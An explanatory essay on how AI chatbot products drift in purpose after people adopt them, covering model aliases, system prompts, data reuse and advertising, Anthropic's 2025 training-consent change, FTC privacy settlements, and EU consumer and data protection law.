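# How AI products change purpose after people have come to trust them

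## How an AI product can change after people adopt it

A chatbot is a service, and the company that runs it can keep changing it for as long as people use it. The company can swap the model that writes the answers, rewrite the model's instructions, find new uses for stored conversations or change how it makes money, all while keeping the same name and icon. People usually choose such a product once, for a particular job, and don't reconsider that choice each time the company changes something they can't see.

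Purpose drift is a change, planned or not, in what a product is for or whose interests it serves after people have adopted it. Either can change without the other. A budgeting app that begins to offer tax advice has a new use but still serves its user. If the same app sticks to budgeting but starts ranking savings accounts by the commission each bank pays, its use is the same but it now serves the banks' interests.

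### Function creep

Scholars of surveillance and data protection have an older term, function creep, for when a system gradually takes on uses beyond its original one. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and is later used to track their attendance or check whether they wear face masks.

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, meaning its intended job, which is narrower than everything the system could do. The change is transformative because it alters the kind of thing the system does, although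 it looks like one more small step. It is imperceptible in the sense that people do not recognise it as a transformation while it happens. This makes it contestable, because the debate that should have accompanied the change never took place.

This is why Koops treats function creep as more than added features. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT interactive quizzes in August 2026 and flashcards in September, it announced both in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), so a student could see what was new and ignore it. Koops says creep differs from innovation because it involves a change in quality that nobody has properly acknowledged as needing discussion. He does not ask for a ban on new functions, but Kornweitz reports him as saying that the people responsible for a system should assess its functioning regularly and, where creep has occurred, argue that the change fits the system's job or take steps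 to make it more acceptable.

Kornweitz objects that this makes repurposing look like an exception, when the makers of algorithmic systems build them to be repurposed. He also asks who gets to define the purpose. One of his cases is the partnership between the UN World Food Programme and the data company Palantir. The partnership made Red Crescent workers in Syria fear for their safety, although the programme said Palantir had no access to personal data. The risk to them came from a use that people could imagine, even though what the software did had not changed.

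The objection is strongest for general chatbots, because a company that sells help with anything has not named a narrow job that the product could depart from. But even a general assistant is supposed to work for the person who asks, so the question of whose interests it serves still applies.

The older concept of *function creep* also misses shifts in emphasis, because the term suggests that a system does more than before. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes a welfare system that keeps the same overall role but shifts towards one side of it, such as control at the expense of support. An observer has to compare the system at different times to see this shift. The term *purpose drift* covers both expansion and shifts in emphasis.

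### The parts that can change separately

Different people control different parts of a deployed chatbot. In the table, "operator" means the company that runs the product, whether or not it built the model.

| Part | Who can change it | What a user would see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer; an operator that rents a model chooses which version to use | Sometimes a new model name; otherwise only different answers |
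| System prompt | The operator | A different tone or emphasis, seldom the text itself |
| Routing between models | The operator or the developer | Faster, slower, better or worse answers |
| Filters | The operator or the developer | A refusal, a warning or a paused conversation |
| Connected tools | The operator, the companies behind the tools, and the user who grants access | New buttons and permission requests |
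| Data flows | The operator and the companies that receive the data | Nothing in the chat; perhaps a new setting |
| Terms | The operator | An email, a banner or a box to tick |
| Revenue | The operator's management or owners | A new price, an advertisement or a purchase button, or nothing |

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, determine most of what it can do. Other software reaches the model through an endpoint, the address where a provider serves it, and each request names a model. Some names are aliases, which the provider may switch to a different version of the model. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases that automatically move to the newest stable Gemini model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests naming the alias "gpt-5.6" went to "gpt-5.6-sol" in July 2026.

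The alternative is a pinned version, a dated model version that the provider promises not to change before retiring it. Anthropic has dropped the date from its newer model names but makes the same promise for them in *Model IDs and versioning*. The promise covers the model's weights and configuration. Anthropic says the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next token from the model's probabilities) can still change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Pinning therefore prevents changes in only one row of the table.

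Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that an ordinary customer has no guarantee that the model behind an endpoint is the same as last week. They list possible causes including further training, edits to the system prompt, different hardware and quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money. People who use a chatbot through an app have even less control. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued with newer models (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

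The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. The operator can easily edit it without retraining the model. In January 2026 OpenAI used a system prompt update to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates exposed users of Grok, the chatbot on X, to altered system prompts. Anthropic publishes only part of its apps' prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published text applies to some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions.

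Routing decides which model answers. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the model that ChatGPT users fall back to after they reach their usage limit. Neither the old model nor the new one appeared in the menu, because both were fallbacks. Filters run alongside the model and can interrupt it. For example, the monitoring OpenAI added with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 can pause a conversation when the system may have misread the user's instructions.

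Tools extend what a chatbot can do. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that when he asked Claude to list its tools, it named 23, including a weather lookup, a search through past conversations and a tool for recommending Claude apps.

Changes to how a product uses people's data are the least visible. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes separate permissions for commercial uses such as advertising, for AI training and evaluation, for sharing with others, and for human review. This is useful because a company can change one of these uses and leave the rest alone. A default can matter as much as a policy. Since 14 September 2026, when users newly connect their health records, ChatGPT can by default draw on them when relevant without asking each time, except for sensitive actions. OpenAI justified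 this by noting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen that setting, though nearly 30% had not.

### Three routes, and one homework assistant

An AI product's purpose can drift through updates, new uses of data or a new business model. A hypothetical homework assistant shows how each works. A small company sells it to families for a monthly fee and promises that it will coach children through problems without doing the work for them. The company rents the underlying model from a larger provider through a model alias. The assistant's system prompt includes an instruction to give hints before answers, and the assistant records each child's mistakes so that it can return to weak spots.

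An update can change what the product is for. Suppose the provider points the alias at a newer model, which is better at mathematics but more often writes out the full solution despite the instruction. Children finish sooner, and within a term the coaching product has become a way to get homework done, though nobody at either company decided that it should. If the company then sees that usage has risen and deletes the instruction, it is choosing that change.

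The company can use data in new ways without changing what users see. Suppose it trains its own model on the children's conversations, and later sells tutoring firms a list of pupils who struggle with fractions. The children still get the same hints. Something similar happened to the databases in which American states record prescriptions. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, they began as tools for prescribers, state laws then opened them to law enforcement, and many jurisdictions now use the same data in criminal investigations.

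A new business model changes the company's incentives. If the company makes the assistant free and a tutoring chain pays it for every pupil who books a lesson, the company earns more from a child who stays stuck than from one who understands. A team that tests several versions and keeps whichever brings the most bookings could then end up with a model that withholds help, without anyone ordering or even discussing it.

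Actual products also gain new sources of income and new kinds of customer, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI brought in advertising. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes two features launched in November 2026. Business Hub lets companies claim their business in ChatGPT, connect a product feed and see how often the chatbot mentions them. Wallet lets an agent pay for purchases the user approves. Neither feature shows that ChatGPT's answers have changed, but businesses now have more at stake in those answers, and their interests may differ from those of the person asking.

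### Improvement, fault, change of behaviour, change of purpose

Suppose a parent notices that the homework assistant's hints have become shorter. The change could have several causes, which would all look the same on the screen. The company may have improved the hints after finding that children learn more from short ones. A routing error may be sending algebra questions to a weaker model, which is a fault. The company may simply prefer a brisker style, a change of behaviour that some families will like and others will not. Or it may have shortened the hints so that more pupils get stuck and book lessons, and only in that case has the assistant's purpose changed.

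On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning on its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update mistakenly reduced reasoning time on the Extended setting, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. Until then, users on Standard or Extended could not tell from the model's answers whether OpenAI had reduced its reasoning time on purpose or by mistake.

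Faults can also be large. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A careful outside test during those weeks would have found a real change that did not reflect a new purpose.

A detected change therefore does not prove that the product's purpose has changed. The purpose can also change without affecting the assistant's answers, so no test of those answers would reveal the sale of the fractions list. Evidence about purpose has to come from elsewhere, such as who pays the company, the terms of its contracts, and which numbers its teams have to raise.

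Cost-cutting is hard to classify. A company that shortens hints to save on computing makes the product slightly worse for users for its own benefit, but the product still exists to coach children, so most people would call this a change of behaviour rather than of purpose. That label would be harder to defend if the company cut so much that the coaching became a pretext for collecting the fee, but there is no exact point at which the label stops applying.

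### Why trust from before the change matters

When a family signs up for the homework assistant, they can compare rival products and walk away without losing anything. A year later, the child opens the assistant without thinking and the parents have stopped checking its answers. That habit may have been reasonable, because the product coached well when they formed it. But the product now earns its money from bookings, so their past experience is weak evidence of how it behaves today. They will keep relying on it until something prompts them to look again.

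Stored history adds to this. The assistant's record of a year of mistakes makes it more useful than any new assistant, and the family may be unable to take that record elsewhere. When OpenAI retired its Atlas browser in August 2026, it warned users that bookmarks, open tabs and browsing history would not transfer automatically. Users kept access to their ChatGPT conversations and could export bookmarks and passwords, but they had to do this themselves. OpenAI also plans to retire custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that users build inside ChatGPT. It has promised a way to migrate them to plugins and advises people to test the migrated versions.

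Because leaving a product can be difficult, someone who stays after it changes purpose doesn't necessarily approve of the change. They may not have noticed it, or may find it too hard to leave. The same inertia also helps users, because it lets them receive thousands of small fixes without having to think about them. A company that had to win its users over again for every update would ship fewer of those fixes.

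### Four views of what companies owe

One view is that a company may change its product as it likes if it gives users clear notice and a workable way to leave. A stricter view is that people agreed to a particular purpose, so a new purpose needs new permission. Others argue that some new uses, such as turning a child's difficulties into sales leads, should be off limits even when the user clicks "agree". A fourth view is that people who built habits or work around a version have a claim to keep it, at least for a time.

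Part of this disagreement is about values, which evidence will not settle, and the rest is about facts. Telling people about changes and letting them leave protects them only if they notice the changes and are able to act on them. Asking for new permission achieves little if people approve the request without reading it. The case for fixed limits is stronger if advertising changes what a chatbot does for its users in ways they cannot see. A right to keep the old version is of little use unless someone can check that it hasn't changed, which depends on what outsiders, companies and regulators can each detect.

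## The view that notice and a way out are enough

A company that promised never to change its chatbot would have to leave known faults in place. Its filters would fall behind new kinds of fraud, and its model would keep making mistakes that newer models avoid. Companies that run these products therefore argue that they must be free to change them, and that they treat users fairly as long as they announce a change clearly and let people refuse it or leave.

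The case extends to new uses of data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told users that their chats would help the company detect harmful content more accurately, flag fewer harmless conversations and build models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar argument from Microsoft, that the more varied the conversations its models learn from, the better they will handle regional languages and local references. This is plausible, since a few hundred paid testers can't reproduce everything that millions of people ask. The benefits also reach users who keep their own chats out of training.

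Companies also need income, and they say that a new source of it can keep a product cheap or free. OpenAI has defended advertising in ChatGPT partly by saying that it pays for wider access. Amazon made a related argument for putting adverts in Prime Video. According to a German judgment, BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026), Amazon told subscribers in January 2024 that limited advertising would let it keep investing in programmes. It also said that the price of membership would stay the same and that subscribers could pay €2.99 more a month to avoid the adverts.

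The view also rests on respect for people's judgement. Some families would rather have a free assistant with adverts than a paid one without, and a company can't know which families these are until it offers the choice. If every change needed every user's agreement, a few people could block a change most of the others wanted, or force the company to run the old and new versions side by side. The company could also have closed the product, and someone who can stop using the changed version seems no worse off than if it had.

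### Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive

EU law contains a version of this view in Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive. The article covers digital services that companies supply to consumers over time. If a company wants to change such a service, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason, the consumer must not have to pay more, and the company must explain the change clearly. These conditions don't apply to updates that only keep the service up to the standard the contract and the law require.

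If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give notice reasonably far in advance on a durable medium (a form the consumer can keep, such as an email). The notice must describe the change, its timing and the right to end the contract. Consumers can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. They lose that right if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard.

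According to its recitals, the directive also covers free services for which people provide personal data, unless the company collects the data only to supply the service or meet legal requirements. Member states may not add stricter requirements on the matters the directive covers.

Suppose the company behind the homework assistant charges European families €10 a month. On 1 March it tells parents by email that from 1 April each hint will come with an offer of a paid lesson from a tutoring chain. The fee will stay the same.

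The assistant would work as promised without these offers, so the company has to meet the conditions. Its contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. A clause that reads only "we may change the service at any time" gives no reason. A clause that permits sponsored offers in order to fund free accounts does give one, but Article 19 doesn't list valid reasons, so a court might have to decide whether this one qualifies. The company meets the condition on cost because the fee is unchanged, and the email gives parents a month's warning in a form they can keep.

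The parents' options depend on how much the offers get in the way. If a single line of text appears under each hint, the company can argue that the harm is minor, in which case Article 19 gives the parents no right to cancel. If the child has to close an advert before every hint, the harm is probably more than minor. The 30 days then run from 1 April, the later of the two dates, so the parents have until 1 May to cancel free of charge. The company could avoid this by letting them keep the assistant without offers for the same €10, but if it charged €3 extra for that version, they could still cancel.

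This protection depends on whether the change affects the family's use of the product. If the company left the hints unchanged but sold the tutoring chain a list of pupils who struggle with fractions, the parents might have no right to cancel under Article 19, because the assistant would work as before. They would have to rely on data protection law.

A contract must also be clear enough for people to tell when a company has departed from it, and the Prime Video dispute shows how hard that can be. Amazon had told subscribers by email that they did not need to do anything. The Munich regional court (LG München I) found the email misleading in *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots* (2025). It held that the contract was for viewing without advertising breaks, except in live programmes, and that Amazon needed customers' consent to change this. Amazon had denied that it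 was changing the contract or the digital product within the meaning of the German provision that implements Article 19. Seven months later BayObLG, Bavaria's highest civil court, dismissed a separate damages claim that more than 180,000 consumers had joined. It held that Amazon's implied statement that it was entitled to make the change did not break the rule against misleading customers. Two and a half years after the email, German courts had given opposite answers about whether it was misleading. The adverts began on 5 February 2024, so a subscriber with a right to cancel under Article 19 would have had to use it by early March, long before either court ruled.

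### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic's decision to train on consumers' chats is a good test of this view, because the company gave notice and offered a way to refuse, but had earlier promised something different. In a statement that Willison (2024) quoted in June 2024, Anthropic called privacy a core principle and said that it did not train its generative models on users' data without their explicit permission, and had not used any such data so far. Axios reported in *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) that this default covered both consumers and businesses. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed three exceptions: conversations flagged for safety review, material that users had reported (for instance, through feedback buttons), and chats from people who had explicitly opted in.

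On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from people on its Free, Pro and Max plans if they allowed it. The change did not apply to its products for workplaces, government and education, or to software that uses its models through an API. It covered old conversations only if users resumed them, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may use the entire related conversation. Someone who reopened a chat from 2024 could therefore let Anthropic train on messages they had written under the earlier promise.

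The switch for training also determines how long Anthropic keeps the data:

| | Training switch on | Training switch off |
|---|---|---|
| New and resumed chats | Anthropic may train on them | Anthropic does not train on them, apart from the cases below |
| Retention | Five years | 30 days |
| Chats flagged for safety review | Anthropic may use them to improve its safety systems | Same |
| Chats sent as feedback | Anthropic keeps them for up to five years and may train on them | Same |

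Existing users at first had until 28 September to decide, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic later moved the date to 8 October and listed the change as a minor update in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

Existing users made that selection in a pop-up window. Hayden Field (2025) described it on the day of the announcement in The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. The heading, in large letters, was "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". Below it was a notice that new terms would take effect on 28 September and that users could accept them straight away. The window had a big black "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a line about allowing Anthropic to train on chats and coding sessions, with a switch beside it that was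 already on. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* also mentions a faint "Not now" button.

Anthropic presented this as a choice for users and told them they were always in control of the setting. A good deal supports that reading. The company asked existing users directly instead of leaving them to find the change in a revised policy. Those who said no could keep the same plan and change their minds later. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* calls this a "quiet change", which is hard to reconcile with a window that people had to answer.

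Critics looked at what happened to users who didn't read the notice. Wheeler (2025) described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Connie Loizos (2025), in TechCrunch's *Anthropic users face a new choice*, said it fit a familiar pattern of designs that practically guarantee that many users won't realise the terms have changed. The Decoder called the window a dark pattern, a design that steers people towards the option the company prefers.

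The critics are right that the setting was an opt-out default, even though Anthropic showed it to everyone, because a person who pressed the prominent button without reading had allowed training. The window also combined two decisions, whether to accept the new terms and whether to share chats, and gave the second much less prominence. Yes and no buttons of equal size would have fitted Anthropic's description better, but research on defaults suggests they would probably have brought in fewer chats. The two sides' real disagreement is over whether pressing "Accept" with the switch already on counts as the "explicit permission" of the 2024 pledge.

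The Decoder also argued that the design was unlawful in Europe, where a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. That rule settles the question only if a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that referred to the EU's data protection regulation claimed a different ground, legitimate interest. This allows a company to process data it needs for its business unless people's rights outweigh that interest. A regulator would then have to weigh the benefits of training against its effects on users.

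### What leaving can undo

Users who turned the switch off in the pop-up lost very little. They kept their plan and their conversations, and Anthropic could use their chats only in the exceptional cases. The company's argument works well for them because they could refuse the change without leaving. Users seldom get a comparable switch when a company replaces a model or adds advertising, so those who object may have to give up the product.

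Refusing late is less effective. Suppose a user accepts the terms on 1 September and turns off the training setting in December. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, this keeps new and stored chats out of future training. The user's data stays in training that has already started and in models already trained. King and colleagues add that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any particular piece of training data. The user therefore has no practical way to find out what three months of conversations contributed, or to remove it.

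Anthropic takes steps to limit the harm. According to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, it removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before using the chat, and it filters or obscures sensitive data. These steps make a model less likely to expose someone's private life, but they do little for a person who objects to having contributed at all.

Leaving the service doesn't solve this problem either. Users can ask Anthropic to delete their personal data, give them a copy or, in some cases, transfer it elsewhere, though Anthropic warns that these rights are limited and that requests about its training data are complex to carry out. A copy preserves what the user wrote, but another company's assistant may not be able to continue from where Claude stopped. When a consumer ends a contract, Article 16 of the EU's Digital Content Directive generally bars the company from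 using content the consumer created with the service. One exception is content that the company has combined with other data and can't separate without disproportionate effort. Personal data is covered by data protection law.

The threat of leaving is also weaker when competitors do the same thing. King and colleagues studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together held nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. After Anthropic's change, all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. A person who left Claude over the new default would therefore find the same default at its largest competitors. The researchers found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta.

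As alternatives outside this group, King and colleagues mention Proton, whose chatbot keeps no conversation logs, and models that people can run on their own computers. OpenAI and Google also offer temporary chats, which they do not use for training. These options help people who already know they want them, but they do less for someone who chose Claude because of its 2024 promise and assumed it still held.

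Business customers are in a stronger position than consumers. King and colleagues found that AI companies typically exclude business customers' data from training, and that OpenAI does so unless the organisation explicitly opts in. This is presumably partly because businesses have secrets and legal duties to protect, and would take a large contract elsewhere if a supplier put those at risk. Consumers also tell chatbots about their health and their families, but no single subscription is worth enough to win the same terms.

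Defenders of this view can reply that the threat of losing users can work even if most people would stay. If a small group of careful users would cancel over bad terms, and the company can't tell in advance who they are, it has a reason to offer everyone better terms. An opt-out switch for training weakens that pressure because careful users can turn training off and stay. The company then keeps their subscriptions while it trains on the conversations of people who never looked at the setting.

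## The view that a new purpose needs new permission

Under this view, a company that wants a new use for data it already holds must ask people again and may go ahead only with those who say yes. This is stricter than offering an opt-out switch, which counts silence as agreement. The reasoning is that people handed over their conversations on stated terms. Those terms made it fair for the company to collect the data, but they don't give permission for other uses. Someone who lends a neighbour a key to water the plants hasn't agreed to let the neighbour rent out the flat, and a note through the door announcing the plan wouldn't change that.

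Cancelling doesn't by itself take back the data a company holds, and the company may have obtained that data by making promises about its use. Suppose the homework company had promised to use its records of children's mistakes only for coaching. If it could drop the promise and keep the records, it would do better than a rival that admitted from the start that it meant to sell such records.

Most people never read the terms, so it may seem odd to say that they agreed to only one purpose. Defenders of this view can reply that the company has to keep the promise it wrote, whether or not anyone read it. People also form expectations from the product itself. Someone who uploads holiday photos to a storage app expects the app to store them, and can be surprised when the company uses them to build a face-recognition business, even without having read a privacy policy.

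The argument fits data better than the other parts of a chatbot, and most of the law that reflects this view concerns data. When a provider replaces a model, it doesn't put anything the user gave it to a new use. A duty to ask permission would have to come from the contract, as it did when the Munich regional court held that Amazon needed subscribers' consent for adverts in Prime Video.

### The American rule on data already collected

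The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies largely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. A company that announces a new policy honestly may not deceive anyone, but it can still act unfairly by applying that policy to data it collected under the old one.

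In 2004, the FTC first brought both charges over a changed privacy policy, against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics reading products. According to the FTC, the company promised on its website not to sell, rent or lend personal information without customers' explicit consent, and never to give anyone information about children under 13. In April 2003, Gateway began renting customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers, along with the age ranges and gender of their children. In June, it rewrote the policy to allow this, without contacting existing customers or marking the change on its site. Until 1 July, it kept renting out information it had collected before the change.

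The FTC charged that the original promises were false and that Gateway had broken a further promise to tell customers about changes. It also alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. In its analysis of the settlement, the FTC stressed that the new practice directly contradicted what Gateway had promised customers when it collected their data.

The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) ended the case and required the company to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. It also barred Gateway from applying any later material policy change to data it already held unless the customer opted in. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The opt-in requirement was stricter than Gateway's old policy, which had offered only a chance to opt out.

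The order was due to end in September 2024 and bound only Gateway, which settled without admitting that it had broken the law. In reply to a comment on the settlement, the FTC said the order did not change the separate federal law on financial privacy. The rule comes from a settlement that no court tested, and other companies follow it mainly because it shows what the FTC may sue over.

Everalbum's photo app, Ever, is a clearer case of purpose drift. According to the FTC, the company added a feature in February 2017 that grouped photos by the faces in them, and switched it on for all mobile app users. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face-recognition technology, which it also sold to businesses. For part of that time, it told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, although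 users outside three American states and the EU had no way to turn it off. It also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. The app had closed by the time the FTC finalized the settlement in May 2021. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reported that Everalbum was by then running a face-recognition business called Paravision.

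The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) of users who had not expressly consented, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, the World Privacy Forum considered this last requirement as significant as the new duty to obtain consent. A trained model keeps much of the value of the data after the company has erased the files. Everalbum had never given its business customers the users' photos, so it could have kept selling the same product if it had only had to delete the photos.

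Regulators can more easily order the deletion of a face-recognition model than of a general chatbot. Everalbum had built four known datasets, so it could work out which models depended on them. A chatbot's developer usually can't isolate one batch of conversations within a model, so a regulator would have to order the whole model deleted. Everyone who relied on that version would lose it, including the people whose data the company had misused. But even the threat of such an order gives companies a reason to record which data went into which model.

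The third case involved a change in privacy policy rather than a new product. 1Health, a genetic testing firm formerly called Vitagene, had told customers that it would share their information only in limited circumstances, such as with their doctor or the testing laboratory. In 2020 it rewrote its policy to allow sharing with other kinds of company, including supermarket chains and supplement makers, and applied the change to existing customers without notifying them or asking their permission. When the FTC brought charges in June 2023, it objected to the rewritten policy itself, and its announcement did not describe any transfer to a supermarket.

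The order, which the FTC made final that September, forbids 1Health from sharing health data with third parties without express consent, whether customers supplied the data before or after the change. The company also had to pay $75,000, which the FTC intended to use for refunds, and tell its laboratories to destroy DNA samples they had kept for more than 180 days. Those terms also settled other charges, including that the company had left nearly 2,400 health reports in online storage that anyone could open.

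### The 2024 warning and the OkCupid settlement

In February 2024, FTC staff applied the rule to AI in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*. They observed that companies that had made privacy commitments now wanted users' data for their AI products and might be tempted to change their policies quietly. They warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start training AI on people's data and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. More broadly, they wrote that a company can't collect data under one set of commitments and then unilaterally abandon them.

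The two statements have different consequences for a company that changes its terms openly. A prominent notice may be enough if the fault is secrecy, but if the fault is acting unilaterally, the company also needs people's agreement. In 2025, Anthropic showed users a pop-up that they had to answer, with training already switched on. This satisfies the narrow statement more easily than the broad one. The law firm Crowell & Moring took the cautious reading in *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) and told companies to notify existing customers and not to apply changes retroactively.

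The post explains how staff read the law and creates no new duty. The FTC has also changed leadership since then. In March 2025, according to Common Dreams, it removed four years of business guidance posts, and Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that at least three posts on AI were also gone. The agency's blog index still listed the February 2024 warning in May 2026, but it is less clear how willing the FTC is to act on it. The law firm Proskauer describes the agency in 2026 as redefining which legal theories it considers sustainable and taking a more restrained view of its own powers. A charge that an openly announced change was unfair would test those powers more than a charge that a company had lied.

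The FTC's first Section 5 privacy case under its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, was about a broken promise. According to the FTC, the dating site OkCupid gave an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data, because OkCupid's founders had invested in that company. That company was Clarifai, which develops face recognition. *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes a 2014 request from Clarifai's founder, who had "just realized" how much "awesome data" OkCupid must have. OkCupid provided the data with no contract and no limits on its use.

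The March 2026 settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they use data. It carries no fine, because the FTC can't impose one for this kind of violation. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out that, unlike many earlier orders, the settlement doesn't require the companies to run a privacy programme. The terms the FTC announced didn't require deletion either. But in April, twelve years after receiving the photos, Clarifai certified that it had deleted them, and it told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of any wrongdoing.

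OkCupid's policy allowed it to share data with others if it told users and let them opt out. The FTC alleged that it did neither. A deception charge holds a company only to what it promised, so OkCupid could have complied by notifying users and offering an opt-out. Only an unfairness charge, like the one in the Gateway case, requires a company to ask users for permission, and the FTC didn't bring one here.

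### The European test for a compatible purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. This principle, called purpose limitation, applies regardless of what a company promised. There is an exception for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, with safeguards.

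A company need not ask for consent to a new purpose that is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors, among others, that the company must consider in judging compatibility when it has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on. Suppose a mother writes to the homework assistant's support desk to report that the assistant marks her son's correct fractions as wrong, and mentions that he has dyslexia. The company collected her message to answer it, and is now considering three other uses for it.

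| Factor in Article 6(4) | Fixing the fault | Training a general model | Targeting adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close: she wrote to get the fault fixed | Loose: the model will do many unrelated jobs | Very weak |
| Context and relationship | A customer would expect this | A customer asking for help probably would not | She described a problem, and the company uses it to sell to her |
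| Nature of the data | A child's difficulty, probably health data, which engineers can leave out | The same, unless the company filters it out | The child's difficulty is what advertisers would pay for |
| Consequences for the people concerned | The assistant works better | Usually slight, but a model can repeat details from its training | Sales pressure on a worried parent, and a commercial profile of a child |
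| Safeguards | Limited access, early deletion | Removing names and sensitive details | Few, because the advert has to reach this family |

Fixing the fault is compatible on almost any reading, and targeting adverts almost certainly isn't. Training could be judged either way. If the company strips out names and health details, it can argue that the use affects the family very little. But the mother wrote about fractions, and a general model has almost nothing to do with her reason for writing. The company would have a stronger case if it trained a small model only to answer support questions. The GDPR doesn't assign weights to the factors, and the company makes the first assessment itself, so a doubtful use may continue for some time before a regulator looks at it.

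Even if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the company must tell people about it before the new use begins. Article 9 separately restricts the use of health data. If the new purpose is incompatible, the company needs consent or a law that permits the use.

A company could try to avoid the test by naming a very broad purpose at the start, such as "improving our services". The EU's data protection authorities advised in a joint 2013 opinion that phrases like "improving users' experience" are usually too vague to count as specific. A more detailed list of purposes that included AI training from the start would be harder to challenge, but it would also let users object before they handed over any data.

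The European test also gives people protection that a request for permission can't. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, separates rules that empower people, such as consent, from rules that protect them whatever they click. He counts the limit on new purposes as a protective rule, because many people click "I agree" to any statement on a screen. His thesis predates the GDPR, but the earlier directive was based on the same principles.

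### Public posts and the Cologne court

Purpose limitation is separate from whether a company has a legal ground for using data, and that ground does not have to be consent. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted Meta's legitimate interest as a sufficient ground for training AI on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The posts included comments, profile pictures, photos and videos, which people had shared to reach other people.

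Meta had planned to start the training in June 2024 but postponed it after the Irish data protection authority, which supervises it in the EU, and others raised concerns. Meta then added a right to object and measures to remove identifying details. The Irish authority did not forbid the revised plan but told Meta to report on its safeguards in October 2025. According to Loschelder (2025), users had until 26 May 2025, the day before training began, to object.

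Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, asked a court for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training its models on the posts. It argued that Meta had not shown that the training was necessary and proportionate. Meta replied that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that it needed the posts to adapt its models to regional customs. The court refused the injunction on 23 May, after the summary review that urgent cases allow.

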